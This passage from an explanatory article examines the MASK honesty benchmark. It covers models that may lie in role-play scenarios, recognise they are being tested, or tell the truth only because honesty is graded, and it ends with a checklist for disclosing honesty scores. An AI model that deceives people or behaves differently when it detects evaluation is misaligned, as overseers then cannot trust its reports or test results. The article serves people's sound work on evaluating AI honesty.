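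Smith and colleagues object, more basically, that models may not take the scenarios seriously. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if writing fiction, describing its posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. MASK would count this as a lie, but an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying to the audience. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real businesses.

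Ren and colleagues tried to avoid obvious role-play, and the models often admitted afterwards that they had lied. Asking a model whether a prompt looks realistic may also make it more suspicious. Still, a model that recognises the test might lie because it thinks it is playing a part, or tell the truth because it knows that honesty is being graded. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of the examples private, which helps to show whether a model has learned the public ones, but not whether it has learned to recognise this type of example.

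A pressure prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it insisted on this so firmly that they thought its belief about itself had probably changed. If so, Gemini was wrong about being Qwen but wasn't lying.

MASK's greatest limitation for the shop is that it leaves out lies of omission, so the laptop reply would pass. A later test, Liar's Bench, includes omissions and evasion through irrelevant truths, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a game by deceiving the other players, and found no significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule one out, and a model can be good at bluffing in a game and still be honest outside it.

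### What a published score should disclose

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports its safety tests, lists separate results for invented facts, false premises, MASK and false claims about the model's own input, alongside a broader automated audit. That is more informative than a single honesty score, but readers also need to know how the tester produced each figure. A published score for honesty or fairness should state:

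- which meaning of the trait it uses, who chose that meaning, and whether misleading omissions count
- the full rubric, the exact version of the judge, and whether the judge's maker also made any of the models scored
- who the human raters were, and how well people agreed with each other, judges with each other, and judges with people on the same replies
- how many violations the human check included and what share of them the scorer caught, separately for each model
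- the corrected result with an interval, and how it counts refusals, evasive answers and "cannot tell"
- whether anyone trained the model on this scorer or on similar scenarios, and whether people have checked the scorer since
- results on scenarios kept out of development, with a second judge, and on a model known to be dishonest
- which situations the test did not cover.

A short version for the shop's assistant might read: "The assistant was honest in an estimated 86% of replies about laptops (95% interval, 77% to 94%), counting misleading omissions as dishonest. The shop did not train the assistant on the test. People last checked the scorer in November. Nobody has tested how the assistant sells anything else."
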